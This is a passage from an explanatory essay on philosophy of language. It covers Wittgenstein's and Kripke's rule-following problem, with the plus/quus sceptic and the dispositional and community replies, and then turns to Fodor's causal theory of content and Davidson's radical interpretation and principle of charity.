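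You might also have the method of projection in mind, perhaps as a picture of two cubes with lines running from one to the other. But people could apply this picture in more than one way too. Wittgenstein adds in §141 that it makes no difference whether the picture is in your imagination or in front of you as a drawing or a model. Everyone in a room could look at the same diagram and still apply it differently, so the difficulty has nothing to do with privacy.

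Wittgenstein grants that the picture suggests one use, and that people generally apply it that way. But if the same picture came to mind twice and led to different uses of the word, he thinks we would deny that the word meant the same both times. This is a problem for Locke's standard of intelligible speech. If ideas are anything like pictures, Ben could have exactly her idea and still misunderstand her.

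People can also understand the same thing with nothing in common in their minds. In §151 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps B tried out formulas until n² + n − 1 worked, or noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that it was easy and wrote down 41. Wittgenstein argues that understanding the series can't consist in any of these events, because the formula could occur to B without his understanding the series. B is entitled to say that he can go on because of the circumstances, for instance that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before.

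### The pupil who adds two

In §185 Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out series of numbers in response to orders such as "+1" and "+2". His teacher has tested him up to 1000, and he has done well. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he is doing, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts them all. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes the order as the rest of us would take "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

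The teacher is sure that 1002 is right because that is what she meant. But when she gave the order, did she also mean that he should write 1868 after 1866, 100,036 after 100,034, and so on? She obviously didn't think of all these steps, since there are infinitely many. She may say that she meant something general, that he should always write the next number but one, and that the individual steps follow from it. But the pupil accepts that instruction too, and they disagree about what follows from it at 1000.

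Wittgenstein doesn't deny that the teacher knew in advance that 1002 comes after 1000. In §187 he says her claim amounts to something like saying that if someone had asked her, she would have answered "1002". He compares it to saying that one would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water. The mistake is to imagine that in meaning the order, her mind had already taken every step before the pupil got there.

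In §198 the objector concludes that whatever he does will agree with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation can't support what it interprets, because it is another sign that people could take in several ways, like the second drawing of the cubes.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem its most discussed form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorses neither the book's sceptical argument nor its solution.

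Suppose that Anna has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picks a low one for convenience.) Ben asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic now suggests that she is wrong. In the past, he says, she used "plus" for a different function, *quus*, which Sider defines in *Kripke on Wittgenstein* as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

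x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum Anna has ever done. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" with its old meaning, she should answer 5 to the new sum. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes the sceptic as asking what makes a person so sure that she used to mean plus rather than quus.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about Anna must make it false. The sceptic asks what that fact is. He doesn't doubt her memory or her arithmetic, and he allows her to know everything about her past behaviour and states of mind. If she still can't find the fact, he concludes that there is no such fact. He can ask the same question tomorrow about today, so there can't be such a fact now either, and nobody would mean anything by any word.

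Anna's past answers can't be the fact, because they fit quus as well as plus. She may reply that she learned to add by a method rather than from a list of answers. She counted out x marbles and y marbles, put them in one heap and counted the heap. But the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 when someone has made the heap by joining two others, one of them with 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can reinterpret an inner formula in the same way, however firmly Anna has it in mind.

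Kripke considers the proposal that meaning plus is an experience with its own special feel. He imagines that he had a distinctive headache whenever he thought of the plus sign, and asks how the headache could help him decide whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57.

The most popular answer appeals to *dispositions*, which are facts about what something would do in various circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Anna would have been disposed to answer 125 even if Ben had never asked. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. Boghossian (1989) argues in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that Kripke's objections to this answer apply to a family of theories that explain content by its causes or by its role in reasoning.

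One objection is that Anna's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. The English philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In a 2015 paper Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass itself. To imagine Anna adding those numbers, we would have to give her a brain perhaps as big as the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives the actual Anna the potential to be world champion. I don't see an easy answer to this reply.

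Another objection is that people make systematic mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions settle what he means, he means some other function, and 28 is the correct answer.

Kripke thinks the deepest problem is that if Anna means plus, she *should* say 125, whereas a disposition implies only that she *will*. This objection is less secure than the other two, because many philosophers, including Boghossian in later work, deny that meaning something by a word puts one under any obligation. But everyone can agree that 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect, and a theory of meaning has to account for at least that.

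In Jared Warren's more careful version (2020), Anna means plus if she nearly always gives the sum in normal situations, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), object that someone who meant a quus-like function, but kept adding by mistake, would have the same disposition. To rule out this case, Warren would have to define a normal situation as one in which Anna means plus, which assumes what he set out to explain. In their November 2026 revision, Miller and Sultanescu still find no successful account of this kind, although they leave room for versions that consider all of a person's dispositions together.

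Many readers will feel that adding is going on in the same way and quadding isn't. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that this naive reply was right. He argued that some properties are more natural than others and that a speaker means the most natural one that fits what she says and does. He called quaddition "worse by a disjunction" because its definition contains an "otherwise". But it is unclear how to rank mathematical functions by naturalness. Also, Anna doesn't work out what she means by comparing hypotheses about her past answers, as she would if she were guessing what a stranger meant. James Shaw has defended a version of the reply that relies only on the everyday notions of regularity and uniformity, without Lewis's theory of natural properties.

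### Kripke's community

Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to concede that the sceptic is right about the missing fact. He compares it to David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume thought that nobody observes one event making another happen, and that people speak of causes when they have seen similar events follow one another many times. Kripke likewise asks when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and what purpose saying so serves.

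People can justifiably say that Anna means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in easy cases, and if she seems to be following the same procedure even when she gets a sum wrong. An answer of 28 to 19 + 19 may pass as a slip, since she could have forgotten to carry the 1, but an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't. Such judgments are useful because people rely on each other to use words in the same way. Someone who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does, and saying that the grocer means "five" by "five" expresses trust that he will.

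If this account of meaning is right, the private diarist means nothing by "S", since nobody could agree or disagree with his use of it. Kripke says that we can still regard a solitary Crusoe as following rules, but that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him. He also denies that the correct answer is by definition the one most people would give, because that would be another theory of dispositions, based on the community's instead of Anna's.

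The community has also added only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask whether *we* have been using "plus" to mean quus all along. Wright (1984) holds that a community can give people a "thinner" notion of correctness. But he thinks it does no better than the would-be private linguist at providing objective meaning, which would fix the right use of a word whatever anyone goes on to say.

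Boghossian questioned whether the solution is coherent. Suppose that "Anna means addition" states no fact and only marks her as reliable with sums. The sentence can still be used correctly or incorrectly, so its use follows a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes it this rule rather than a quus-like one. The solution then needs the kind of fact it gave up. George Wilson defends the solution by arguing that Kripke gives up only one picture of such facts, in which a speaker first picks out a property and then attaches her word to it. Philosophers still dispute whether any other picture can survive the sceptic's questions.

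### Whether there is a paradox

Kripke takes his problem from the opening sentence of §201, which states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because every course of action can be made to accord with it. In the next paragraph Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding. He says the regress of interpretations shows that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation". Candlish and Wrisley object that Kripke treats the paradox as a genuine discovery, though Wittgenstein immediately brushes it aside. They also find it odd that, on Kripke's reading, the community view rules out a private language before the diary passages begin.

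Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker made the first of these objections at length in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They argue that a rule needs nothing to connect it with its applications, because the two were never separate. Knowing the rule "+2" includes knowing that 1002 comes after 1000, and someone who thinks that 1004 comes next hasn't grasped that rule. This seems right about the rule, but the sceptic can accept it and still ask what makes "+2" the rule that the teacher had in mind.

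John McDowell rejects an assumption behind the sceptic's question, that anything in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can determine what fits it. If we grant this, adding another item to the mind won't help, because it will need interpreting too. A walker who sees one of Wittgenstein's signposts goes the way it points without first considering whether it might point backwards. She has learned to react to signposts in this way, and there is an established custom of using them. In §217 Wittgenstein says that when his justifications run out he has reached bedrock, and is inclined to say that this is simply what he does.

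McDowell removes the regress, but Miller and Sultanescu think a plainer question remains about what gives Anna's word one standard of correctness rather than another. McDowell would say this question seems urgent only to someone who wants an explanation that doesn't mention meaning. He may be right that no such explanation is possible, but it would still be surprising if there were nothing informative to say about what sets the standard.

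Boghossian ends his survey sympathetic to a related view. Kripke considered whether meaning plus might be a state of its own kind, unlike a headache or a disposition, but dismissed the idea as desperate and mysterious. Boghossian replies that Kripke gives no argument against facts that don't reduce to anything more basic. He finds it implausible that the meanings of words are facts of this kind, but defensible that the contents of thoughts are. On that view, "plus" means what it does because of the thoughts Anna expresses with it, and nothing simpler explains why those thoughts have the contents they do.

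In 2012 Boghossian raised a new difficulty for this position. If following a rule means accepting it and then inferring what it requires in a particular case, and if inferring is itself rule-following, then each inference will require another. Miller answers, most fully in a 2024 book, that no inference comes between accepting a rule and applying it. Someone who has been trained successfully just applies the rule, and people are alike enough that such training nearly always succeeds.

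### Fodor's inner symbols

Fodor's inner sentences seem open to different interpretations, as other signs are, but he can reply that nobody interprets them. Anna doesn't read her inner code, any more than a pocket calculator reads its own circuits. The symbols cause other symbols and, eventually, speech and movement. This is a good answer to the regress of interpretations, but it doesn't explain why a given symbol is about horses rather than cows.

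Fodor developed a causal explanation in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990). Roughly, Anna's inner symbol means "horse" because horses cause it to occur in her mind. This must be incomplete, because a cow on a dark night may cause the symbol too. If the symbol meant whatever caused it, it would mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and Anna would not be mistaken in applying it to the cow. Smith's failure to carry raised the same problem.

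Fodor argues that cows on dark nights cause Anna's inner symbol for horses only because horses cause it. If horses stopped causing it, cows would too, but if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because Anna bought a torch, horses would still cause it. He calls this *asymmetric dependence* and uses it to distinguish mistaken uses of the symbol from correct ones. If he is right, an inner symbol can have correct and incorrect uses without a community.

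The main objection to Fodor's theory is that it seems to rely on meaning to explain meaning. Horses cause the symbol by looking a certain way, and a cow in the dark causes it by looking the same. If that look stopped producing the symbol, neither animal would produce it, so it isn't obvious why cows' producing it should depend on horses' producing it and not the reverse. The natural explanation is that Anna means *horse* and would correct herself if she saw the cow by daylight. Fodor holds that the dependence is enough, whatever explains it, but critics want a reason to believe it holds that doesn't presuppose what she means. Addition is an even harder case, since numbers don't cause anything.

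Even if Fodor's theory is correct, nobody could discover what Anna's symbol means by examining the symbol alone, because its meaning depends on its causal links with horses. Ben's symbol could be physically different and still have the same content.

### Agreement in judgements

In §§240–242 of the *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, Wittgenstein considers what people who understand each other have in common. He begins by observing that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. An objector asks whether human agreement, then, decides what is true and what is false. The German words are *richtig* and *falsch*, which can also mean correct and incorrect. Wittgenstein answers that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in *form of life*, not in opinions.

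He doesn't define the phrase, but his examples suggest that it covers ways of acting and reacting that people share, partly by nature and partly through training. For instance, children look where an adult points, whereas cats, as Candlish and Wrisley remark, react in all sorts of ways. A teacher could hardly begin to teach children who reacted to pointing as cats do.

Wittgenstein says in §242 that understanding each other requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. If two carpenters defined a centimetre in the same way but hardly ever got similar results when they repeatedly measured the same plank, they wouldn't be measuring anything. Similarly, if Anna and Ben explained "red" by pointing to the same card but seldom agreed about which cups were red, the explanation would be useless.

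The majority can still be wrong. Two carpenters can both get the length of a plank wrong if they use a warped ruler. The practice of measuring requires broad agreement in results, but the correct length depends on the plank, not on what most people say. Measuring also requires nature to be regular. In §142 Wittgenstein remarks that there would be no point in weighing cheese to fix its price if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

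In §207 Wittgenstein imagines a country whose people go about ordinary activities and make sounds that seem like speech. If somebody gags one of them, his actions fall into confusion, as ours would. But an explorer can't learn their language, because there is no regular connection between their sounds and what they do. Wittgenstein concludes that there isn't enough regularity to call it a language. Even if a vivid picture came to each of them with every sound, the pictures would not help the explorer or make the sounds a language.

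None of this refutes Kripke's sceptic. People who have agreed about every sum so far might still disagree about the next one. Speakers rely on the agreement Wittgenstein describes, but they cannot prove that it will last. Anna and Ben rely on it when Anna says that her arm hurts. They both treat a fall as a likely cause of pain and a wince as a sign of it, and expect someone who hears the complaint to let go of the arm. If Ben differed in most of these ways, having an ache exactly like hers would not help him understand her.

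Philosophers who accept this much disagree about whether speakers must also mean the same things by their words. Verheggen distinguishes a communitarian view, on which a person's first language depends on meaning what some community means, from an interpersonal view, which requires only that she has used some of her words to communicate with others. She defends the interpersonal view, drawing on Davidson, most recently in a 2025 essay. If she is right, Anna may use a word by a standard that nobody else follows, and Ben can understand her if he can work out that standard.

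## Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Ben can understand Anna even if she uses a word by a standard of her own, as long as he can work out what it is. Davidson asked what a listener would have to know to do this, and how the listener could learn it by watching and listening. His answer combines a theory of when each of the speaker's sentences is true with a procedure for testing that theory against what the speaker says and does.

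### Why truth replaces meaning

People learn a language in a finite time and can then understand any number of sentences they have never heard. Davidson (1967) argues in *Truth and Meaning* that explaining this requires a theory of how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words.

Giving every word an object as its meaning does not explain how words combine to say something. If "Theaetetus" stands for the man Theaetetus and "flies" for the property of flying, we have only two items on a list, whereas someone who says "Theaetetus flies" says something about the man. Adding a third object, such as the relation between a thing and its properties, just makes the list longer.

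A rule works better than assigning an object to each word. Davidson considers the phrase "the father of Annette", which a speaker can lengthen indefinitely ("the father of the father of Annette"). A single rule covers all such phrases. If you put "the father of" in front of an expression that refers to someone, the result refers to that person's father. The rule doesn't assign any object to the words "the father of". Davidson concludes that meanings, understood as objects, do not "oil the wheels of a theory of meaning". He rejects them because he finds them useless, not because they are abstract or obscure.

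Davidson wants rules of this sort for whole sentences. For a theory of German written in English, the results might take the form "s means that p", for example "'Schnee ist weiss' means that snow is white". But replacing "snow is white" with "grass is green", which is also true, makes that a false statement about German. Only a sentence with the same meaning can safely replace "snow is white". So anyone deriving such statements from rules would already need to know which sentences mean the same, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

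Davidson therefore replaces "means that" with "is true if and only if", which requires only that the two sides be both true or both false. The result is a *T-sentence*:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

In the 1930s, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to derive sentences of this form for the artificial languages that logicians use. He took translation for granted, requiring the right-hand side to translate the sentence on the left, and used it to define truth. Davidson instead takes truth for granted and tries to use it to explain meaning. He says that someone who knew the conditions under which every sentence of a language is true would understand the language, in one good sense of the word.

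### A truth theory with six rules

Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives a truth theory for a tiny part of French, with two names, two predicates and words for "not" and "and". Without his logical notation, its rules are roughly as follows:

- "Marie" refers to Mary.
- "Jean" refers to John.
- A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person the name refers to is sleeping.
- A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if the person the first name refers to loves the person the second name refers to.
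- "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
- Two sentences joined by "et" are true if and only if each of them is true.

Suppose someone who knows these rules comes across the sentence "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie". She can work out its truth condition line by line:

1. By the rule for "et", the whole sentence is true if and only if "Marie dort" is true and "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true.
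2. By the rule for "dort", "Marie dort" is true if and only if the person "Marie" refers to is sleeping.
3. By the rule for "Marie", that person is Mary, so "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping.
4. By the rule for "ce n'est pas le cas que", the other half is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true.
5. By the rule for "aime", "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if the person "Jean" refers to loves the person "Marie" refers to.
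6. By the rules for the two names, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John loves Mary.
7. So "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and John doesn't love Mary.

The two names and two predicates yield only six simple sentences, but speakers can use "et" and "ce n'est pas le cas que" to build an unlimited number of new ones, and the rules cover them all. The derivation also shows what each word contributes. No rule mentions an idea, an image or anything else in a French speaker's mind.

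An English speaker can learn from the theory that "dort" applies to people who are sleeping, but the theory doesn't explain what sleep is. Davidson accepts this limit. He says that "'Bardot is good' is true if and only if Bardot is good" is an acceptable T-sentence, and that it leaves any mystery about goodness unresolved.

Real languages are much harder to describe. Many sentences are true when one person says them and false when another does, so Davidson makes truth a relation between a sentence, a speaker and a time. "I am tired", spoken by a person at a certain time, is true if and only if that person is tired at that time. Anna's "My arm hurts" works the same way, so Ben needs to know who is speaking and when. Other constructions are harder to treat this way. Calling someone a good actress doesn't mean that she is good and is an actress, so "good" can't work there as "et" and "dort"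 do above. Davidson lists adverbs, sentences about belief, questions and commands among the unsolved problems. Linguists and philosophers have since worked on all of these, often within his framework.

### True theories that give the wrong meaning

Since "if and only if" requires only that both sides agree in truth, this is also a true statement:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

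Nobody could learn from it what the German sentence means. Davidson replies that an interpreter has to judge the theory as a whole. A theory with this consequence would presumably connect "Schnee" with grass or "weiss" with green, and would then go wrong when a German speaker pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee".

In 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar showed that this isn't enough. Ludwig illustrates the problem by changing the rule for "dort" so that a name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping *and the earth moves*. The earth does move, so every T-sentence that follows from the new rule is true, even when speakers point at things. But someone who says "Marie dort" isn't talking about the earth.

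Davidson answered that T-sentences have to be laws, which hold in circumstances that never arise as well as in actual ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true if and only if snow was white, even in a world where snow was some other colour. This requirement rules out T-sentences that pair "Schnee ist weiss" with "grass is green" or "the earth moves", since grass could have been red and the earth could have stood still. It doesn't rule out a T-sentence that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to "snow is white", because 2 + 2 = 4 in all circumstances.

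Ludwig concludes that knowing a true theory, even a lawlike one, isn't enough to interpret a speaker. The interpreter must also know that the theory's rules explain each foreign word by an English expression that translates it. This seems right, but it means that she needs evidence from outside the theory that her rules are the right ones, and she can't assume at the start that she knows what any of the words mean.

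### Kurt and the rain

Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) begins with Kurt, who says "Es regnet". Under the right conditions, we know he has said that it is raining. Davidson asks how an interpreter could find this out with no dictionary, no translator and no information about what Kurt believes. He calls this task *radical interpretation*. He adapted the idea from Quine, whose "radical translator" tries to produce a translation manual. Davidson thinks the same question arises between speakers of English, though they rarely notice it.

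The interpreter has to work out both what Kurt's words mean and what he believes. He accepts "Es regnet" partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If she knew either the meaning or the belief, she could work out the other, but she knows only that he accepts the sentence.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the attitude of *holding true*, which a speaker has toward a sentence when he accepts it as true. The interpreter can often detect this attitude without understanding the sentence. For example, someone who overhears an argument in a language she doesn't know can often tell when a speaker is sincerely asserting something. As Ludwig notes, Davidson assumes that an interpreter could ultimately identify this attitude from behaviour, and that for most of what they believe, speakers hold true a corresponding sentence.

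The interpreter notes the circumstances in which people hold a sentence true. One Saturday at noon, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true while rain is falling around him. After many such observations of Kurt and others, she ventures a generalisation:

Speakers of German hold "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them then.

She treats this as evidence for a T-sentence:

"Es regnet", spoken by someone at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near that speaker then.

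The generalisation is about what people accept, and the T-sentence is about what is true. To get from one to the other, the interpreter has to assume that people are usually right about whether it is raining near them. This is one use of the *principle of charity*, the policy of treating speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. She holds belief steady to solve for meaning. Kurt and his neighbours sometimes make mistakes about the rain, so Davidson looks for the theory that fits best and doesn't expect the generalisation to hold without exception.

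"Es regnet" is only one sentence, and the interpreter wants rules like the ones for French. Davidson suggests that she begin with logic. She looks for sentences that nearly everybody always accepts or always rejects, and for the ways people infer some sentences from others. If speakers accept two sentences joined by "und" when, and only when, they accept both, then "und" probably means "and". If they accept a sentence with "nicht" when, and only when, they reject the sentence without it, then "nicht" probably means "not". Davidson would fit this logic onto the language all at once, as a grid, rather than word by word.

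The interpreter next considers sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change, such as "Es regnet", "Das ist Schnee" and "Das ist weiss". These help her work out individual predicates. Once she has rules for "Schnee" and "weiss", she can predict the truth condition of "Schnee ist weiss" before anyone says it.

The remaining sentences are ones that speakers accept or reject regardless of their surroundings, or that they disagree about, such as sentences about God or the causes of a war. The interpreter approaches these through the words they share with sentences she already understands.

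Her first guesses about meaning let her attribute more beliefs to Kurt. These may show that some of the guesses were wrong, so she revises as she goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as mutual adjustment that continues until her accounts of meaning and belief fit each other and his behaviour. More than one theory may fit equally well. Davidson calls this indeterminacy and does not regard it as a defeat.

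### The sprinkler outside the window

An invented example shows why an interpreter following charity should not simply choose whichever meaning makes the speaker right most often.

Suppose Tomas speaks a language the interpreter doesn't know. On twenty occasions, while he sits indoors by a window, she checks whether he accepts a certain sentence. It rains on ten of them. On one of the dry occasions, a garden sprinkler is running outside the window.

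| Outside the window | Occasions | Occasions on which Tomas accepts the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10 | 9 |
| No rain, sprinkler running | 1 | 1 |
| No rain, no sprinkler | 9 | 0 |

If the sentence means "It is dry", meaning that no rain is falling, Tomas is wrong on eighteen of twenty occasions. He is right only once when he accepts it with the sprinkler on and once when he rejects it in the rain. If it means "It is raining", he is wrong twice. If it means "Water is falling outside the window", he is wrong only on the rainy occasion when he rejects it.

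The interpreter can dismiss "It is dry" straight away. Tomas has good eyesight and a clear view, and nothing explains why he would nearly always be wrong about whether it is raining.

Choosing between the other two is harder. "It is raining" leaves him with two mistakes, one more than "Water is falling outside the window", but both are easy to explain, so neither gives her a reason to reject that interpretation. When the sprinkler was on, water was running down the glass, and anyone in his chair might have taken it for rain. Suppose she also remembers that on the rainy occasion he got wrong, there was only a fine drizzle and he was reading with his back to the window.

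Counting mistakes has a worse problem, because the interpreter can remove any mistake by adding an exception to the meaning. If the drizzle fell on the seventh occasion, she could suppose that the sentence means "Water is falling outside the window and this is not the seventh occasion". Tomas would then be right all twenty times. She could do the same for any speaker, so under the rule "choose the meaning that produces most agreement", nobody would ever count as mistaken about anything. The theory that identifies meaning with dispositions had a similar difficulty with Smith, who forgets to carry when he adds.

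To decide between rain and falling water, she needs more evidence. She might take Tomas outside and show him the sprinkler. If he laughs and takes the sentence back, he probably meant that it was raining, but if he points at the water and repeats it, he probably didn't. She can also look at how he uses the same words elsewhere. If one of them appears in sentences about clouds, harvests and last year's floods, "rain" fits much better than "water falling outside the window".

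In Davidson's own example, you and a friend see a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and his view clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You decide by asking which explanation makes better sense of him, given what he could see.

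Davidson was not always this clear. In *Truth and Meaning* he wrote that we must "maximize agreement" with a speaker, partly to warn that we might otherwise not make sense of what the speaker is talking about. He later preferred to say that we should optimise agreement, and when he collected his essays in 1984 he wrote that interpretation aims at understanding, not agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the earlier wording misleading, because an interpreter will attribute a belief she thinks false if what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable.

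### Coherence, correspondence and humanity

Davidson eventually divided charity into two principles. Under the *principle of coherence*, the interpreter should find a good deal of logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts. Under the *principle of correspondence*, she should assume the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances.

Coherence lets her recognise words such as "und" and "nicht", which don't correspond to anything in the landscape. But she can't use it to determine whether Tomas's sentence is about rain or dry weather. If she translates it as "It is dry" wherever it occurs, every logical relation between his sentences can remain the same. Under this translation, he could be consistent and still wrong eighteen times out of twenty. Correspondence excludes the translation because it connects his sentence to the weather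 outside the window.

The principle of correspondence applies most directly to sentences such as "There goes a rabbit", where the speaker is looking at what he is talking about. It gives much less guidance about ghosts or the origin of the universe. An interpreter can attribute very strange beliefs about such things to the speaker if she can see how he might have come to hold them.

In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* in place of charity. Under this principle, the interpreter should attribute to a speaker a pattern of beliefs, desires and connections to the world as similar to her own as possible. Grandy imagines that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher". Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, and that man isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is out of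 sight in the garden, and he *is* a philosopher. If the interpreter aims only to make Paul right, she will say that he is talking about the man in the garden. The principle of humanity leads her to the more sensible conclusion that Paul has made a natural mistake about the man in front of him.

The sprinkler is a similar case. The interpreter knows that it did not rain, but she also knows that in Tomas's chair she would have believed it had. By the principle of humanity, she should therefore expect his mistake. Ludwig observes that Davidson's principle of correspondence moves towards Grandy's principle. The two still differ, but mainly in emphasis, at least for beliefs about one's surroundings.

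The two approaches differ more over reasoning. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, though "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone. An interpreter who insisted on complete coherence would have to conclude that these people meant something unusual by "probable" or "and", and some psychologists did argue that many participants took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Under the principle of humanity, she can say instead that they made a mistake she might easily have made herself.

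Davidson only needs people to be mostly logical. The experiment can reveal an error in reasoning only if the participants understood the story and the question, and it would be hard to conclude that they did if their thinking about everything else was just as confused.

### Whether charity is optional

Davidson's principle of charity is a precondition of interpretation, not an act of kindness or an optimistic guess about how clever people are. He argues that if an interpreter can't find a pattern of beliefs in a creature's behaviour that is mostly consistent, and mostly true by her standards, she has no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any particular attribution may be wrong, but the principle itself cannot be, because all interpretation presupposes it.

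Part of Davidson's argument, from "Thought and Talk" (1975), is that only a background of true beliefs can establish what a false belief is about. People say that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. Davidson asks whether it is clear that a man is thinking about the earth if he doesn't believe that it is large, that it is solid or that it moves round a very hot star. We might still say he is, since he stands on the earth and digs in it, and presumably has many true beliefs about that. But if we took those away too, it would no longer be clear what his false belief was about.

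Suppose the interpreter makes no assumption about whether Tomas is usually right. Then "It is dry" fits her record as the meaning of his sentence, as long as she also supposes that whenever it rains, he believes it is dry. Any other meaning will fit too, if she attributes strange enough beliefs to him. So she cannot learn anything about what his words mean from his behaviour unless she assumes something about his beliefs.

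It doesn't follow that she has to assume he is mostly right. She could instead adopt a principle of "uncharity", according to which people are nearly always wrong about the weather, and it would lead just as definitely to the translation "It is dry". But Tomas puts on a coat and takes an umbrella when he goes out in the rain. She would then have to add that he wants an umbrella in dry weather, or that he believes umbrellas attract the sun, and something equally odd about his coat and the washing on his line. Everything he does shows that he can tell rain from dry weather as well as she can, and the only evidence that he confuses them is her own translation.

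This is a strong argument for charity about ordinary surroundings, but it does not establish how charitable an interpreter has to be. Saying that most of a speaker's beliefs are true suggests that they can be counted, and it is hard to see how. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Henry Jackman considers the statement "My bed will not turn to oatmeal when I sleep". Most people would agree with it if asked, but many would hesitate to say that they already believed it. If it counts as a belief, everybody has countless true beliefs of this kind, and it is easy to be mostly right. If it doesn't, someone with elaborate theories about demons might be mostly wrong, even though others would easily understand him when he asked for the salt.

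Davidson also moves from what an interpreter has to assume about speakers to a more ambitious claim about what speakers have to be like. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he argues that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs differed radically from her own. But perhaps there could be such people, and we would fail to recognise them as speakers. Fodor can say that if a creature has inner symbols with the right causal connections, it has beliefs whether or not anybody could discover them.

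Davidson can reply that meaning is essentially public, so there is nothing to meaning beyond what an interpreter could find out. The argument succeeds with this premise, but the premise is a substantial claim, and a philosopher who starts from Fodor's picture of the mind has no reason to grant it. Jonathan Ellis makes a similar criticism in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, where he argues that Davidson's whole approach depends on a prior confidence that minds are open to interpretation, which many philosophers do not share.

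One might defend Davidson more cautiously. In *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, Martin Stokhof concedes that people can object to treating charity as a condition of all interpretation, but he asks whether rival theories that drop this condition are still about the same thing. For some theoretical purpose, we might call a hidden, wholly alien set of inner states "beliefs", but those states wouldn't help to explain how Ben understands Anna, since he can interpret her.

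### What the theory describes

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson presents the theory only as a way of describing what an interpreter is able to do. He doesn't claim that she knows the theory, or that it describes the inner workings of some part of the brain. This is consistent with the fact that hardly anyone who understands French has heard of Tarski, and that children don't learn to speak by tabulating when it rains.

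The six rules for French describe an ability in this sense. Someone who has the ability can tell, for any sentence built from those words, how things must be for it to be true. One person might do this by silently translating into English. Another might have grown up speaking French and understand the sentence at once. A third might picture Mary asleep. The rules describe each of them correctly if all three people get the same results. Davidson adds that if the theory does describe an interpreter's competence, some mechanism in her must correspond to it, but he thinks saying so adds nothing to the theory, which does not explain how the mechanism works.

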